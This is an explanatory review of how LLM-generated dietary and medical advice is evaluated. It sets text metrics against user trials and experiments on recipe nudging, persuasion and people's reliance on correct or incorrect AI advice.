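| Model | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, three references | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLlama | 10.30 | 22.27 | −0.42 |
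| GPT-2 medium | 10.70 | 22.45 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.50 | 25.47 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 17.51 | 27.06 | −0.20 |
| FLAN-T5 base | 20.31 | 34.78 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.16 | 36.48 | −0.14 |

FLAN-T5 had the highest BLEU with one reference, but the researchers read its replies and found many of them contradictory or irrelevant. Llama 3's replies were coherent and suited the problem, so the researchers chose that model. The scores had helped rule out the weakest models, but the top two differed by less than 2 points of BLEU and 0.02 of BLEURT, and which of them had the higher BLEU depended on the number of references.

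Twenty readers also compared 11 template messages with reworded versions. On average, 65% preferred the reworded message and 72% found it more natural. For one pair, four readers reported that the numbers had changed, for example that the user had reached 40% of a protein goal instead of 60%. Even so, 70% of the readers preferred the reworded version.

The trial ran in May and June 2024. Of the 87 people who started, 81 completed it: 26 with templates only, 27 with rewording, and 28 with rewording and counselling. They logged their meals daily, used the chatbot at least five times a week and filled in a weekly questionnaire about their mood, in return for vouchers. The main measure was how far, in per cent, their intake was from their personal goals. This table shows how much closer they came between the first and last weeks, in percentage points (negative numbers mean they moved further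 away):

| Goal | Templates only | Rewording | Rewording and counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 0.64 | 1.09 | 3.28 |
| Carbohydrate | 2.45 | −0.91 | 6.34 |
| Protein | 4.54 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| Fat | 0.48 | −1.44 | −0.97 |
| Sodium | 1.09 | −9.11 | 7.49 |
| Sugar | 2.58 | −0.31 | −3.16 |

The counselling group improved most on three goals and the template group on the other three. The only statistically significant difference on these goals was for carbohydrate, between the two groups with LLM features. Mood did not differ significantly. The number of messages people sent fell by about half or more in every group. The counselling group kept up its days of use better than the template group (p = 0.02), but the chatbot invited that group every Friday to try the counselling. Of the researchers' 33 comparisons of diet, mood and engagement, two were significant at the 5% level, and chance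 alone would produce one or two.

### Why better text did not lead to better diets

Li and colleagues see a gap between evaluations of text, which rely on metrics and artificial tasks, and what happens when people use it. Some of their more specific explanations involve problems that comparing the text with references could not have revealed. The training replies were often generic, so a generic answer would match them well. Several participants also noticed that the counselling model never saw the user's food diary.

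One participant objected that a reply presenting snacking as a way to give the body energy might encourage a bad habit. For that type of reply, the developers had prompted the model to find a benefit in the user's struggle. The reply did so, and it may well have resembled the references.

Other causes had little to do with the quality of the replies. Between 32% and 59% of each group reported that the chatbot had trouble understanding their messages. It lost access to the food diaries for several days, and the researchers had to retrain the counselling model for the fifth week because they had left out most of the training replies. They also mention that the models were small and that seven weeks may have been too short.

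Their conclusion that these models are unable to promote dietary adherence is stronger than the trial can support. A simple comparison of two groups of 27 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.76 standard deviations or more, a large effect for dietary advice. The weekly measurements help somewhat, but the trial could still have missed a modest benefit. It also tested supportive messages and rewording, not explanations of why a food suits somebody.

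Earlier trials of chatbots were more encouraging. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 19 trials that found small to moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. But according to *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, most of those studies were of low quality, with samples ranging from 25 to 958 people. A chatbot may also help by reminding people to record what they eat, and all three groups in Li and colleagues' trial had that benefit.

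### Explanations, labels and recipe choices

In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues tested something closer to an explanation of a verdict. They showed 240 people six recipes each, three healthier and three less healthy, and asked each person which one they would consider cooking. One group saw only the recipes. Each of the other groups also saw either a traffic-light nutrition label, a short explanation written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, or six hashtags written by the same model. The researchers scored the chosen recipe on a British scale from 4 (healthiest) to 12 (least healthy), based on its sugar, fat, saturated fat and salt.

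| Added to the recipe | Change in score compared with no label | Rated usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM explanation | −1.16 | 3.79 |
| Traffic-light label | −1.12 | 4.08 |
| LLM hashtags | −0.74 | 3.18 |

All three led to significantly healthier choices than no label. El Majjodi and colleagues call the label's effect the strongest, but the differences between the three were not significant. A label that a program can fill in from a database did about as well as a text written for each user. Judging by the published standard errors, the effect of the explanations could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and −1.9.

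The experiment recorded a single choice on a screen, so it can't show what people cooked or ate. It also counted choosing a healthier recipe as a success for everyone. In the published example, the model recommends a dish of greens with 142 calories as ideal for people who want to gain weight. If such a person chose it, that choice would count in favour of the explanation.

### Why persuasion is not enough

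In the recipe experiment, the researchers prompted the model to convince the user to prepare a healthy recipe or to avoid an unhealthy one. The explanations worked in the intended direction because the researchers had decided which recipes were good. If someone had swapped the two instructions, the same model would have generated arguments for the unhealthy recipes, and its score on a measure of persuasion would still have risen with each person it convinced.

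Changing an explanation's wording, without adding facts, can change people's choices. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had 529 people choose between coffees or hotels. When the explanations simply stated how sustainable each option was, people rated them more highly but chose much as before, so the ratings didn't predict behaviour. Sustainable choices rose, to 69% and 67%, only when the model framed the same information persuasively or mentioned what other people choose.

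People's own reports of understanding have similar limits. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public answers to medical questions. Participants rated their understanding at 4.56 out of 5 for AI answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy and 4.53 for those judged accurate. Participants also found the inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers and said they would probably follow them. Factual questions test understanding better. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes experiments of this kind, in which people compare the nutrients in pairs of meals and researchers check whether they learn from the explanations.

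### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A useful explanation should make people more likely to follow advice when it is right and less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. To measure it, they have people make a decision, show them the model's advice and let them decide again. Two rates matter:

- **Adoption of correct advice:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
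- **Resistance to wrong advice:** of the cases where the person was right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who always follows the model's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this measure with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin disease. After answering, the physicians saw a model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 64.6%, but both rates depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

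| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Accuracy still rose overall because the model was usually right. But the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found the advice convincing may have judged its citations more favourably. The study also had no group without citations, and some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

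*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided or when the explanation contradicted itself. This is compatible with the physicians' results, since a source can expose a wrong answer if the reader notices that it doesn't support the claim. A source does harm when it is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, like many of the cited pages in the attribution studies.

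Nutrition suits this kind of test because most people can attempt the tasks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a pictured meal, and an AI system offered suggestions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which people judged the fat content of 24 plates of food and some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Researchers could give people like Ana invented cases and include some false explanations, such as the claim that diseased kidneys need extra protein. They should not give participants false advice about their own diets.

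An evaluation still has to weigh the two rates against each other. Suppose that in 100 disagreements between users and a model, the model is right 90 times. With a forceful explanation, people adopt 80% of the correct advice but resist only 30% of the wrong advice. With a cautious one, they adopt 50% and resist 70%. The forceful explanation leads to 75 good decisions and the cautious one to 52, but people follow wrong advice seven times with the forceful explanation and three times with the cautious one. Those four extra errors outweigh the 27 extra times people follow good advice if following wrong advice is, on average, more than about seven times as harmful as missing good advice. That is plausible for a dangerous combination of a food and a drug, but not for a choice between two breakfast cereals.

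### What trials cost and what only they can show

A simple trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, more than 14 times as many as Li and colleagues had. Effects on health are even harder to detect. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed more than 9,000 patients in Kenya whose clinicians worked with or without a language model. Experts rated the treatment plans and notes in the model group more highly, but treatment failed in about 2% of patients in both groups, with no significant difference. Detecting modest effects on rare outcomes such as death or hospitalisation would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

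Trials also go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues published theirs 16 months after it ended, and the 8-billion-parameter model it tested is far weaker than current ones. Safety rules can make the system in a trial even less like the ones people use. Li and colleagues had to leave out meal recommendations, which users wanted, and considered a trial of an open-ended chatbot too dangerous to be allowed.

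Even an outdated trial with users can reveal problems that tests of the text would miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than a control group that mostly used search engines or trusted websites.

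Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. More was lost afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Tests with exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict these failures. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

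Developers can repeat an experiment on appropriate reliance whenever the model changes, because it takes each participant under an hour. Long trials are better reserved for questions that will outlast a particular model, such as whether advice based on a person's food diary improves their diet more than general advice does.

*NLG Evaluation* (2026) also lists before-and-after studies among the ways to measure real-world impact, but the changes they find might have happened without the model. In a four-week study of 54 people, *Bloom* (2025), an exercise app with an LLM coach, improved users' enjoyment and confidence compared with a version without the LLM. The number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled with both versions. In a study of explanations for food advice, a sensible comparison group would receive the same verdict with a plain nutrition label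 instead of an explanation.
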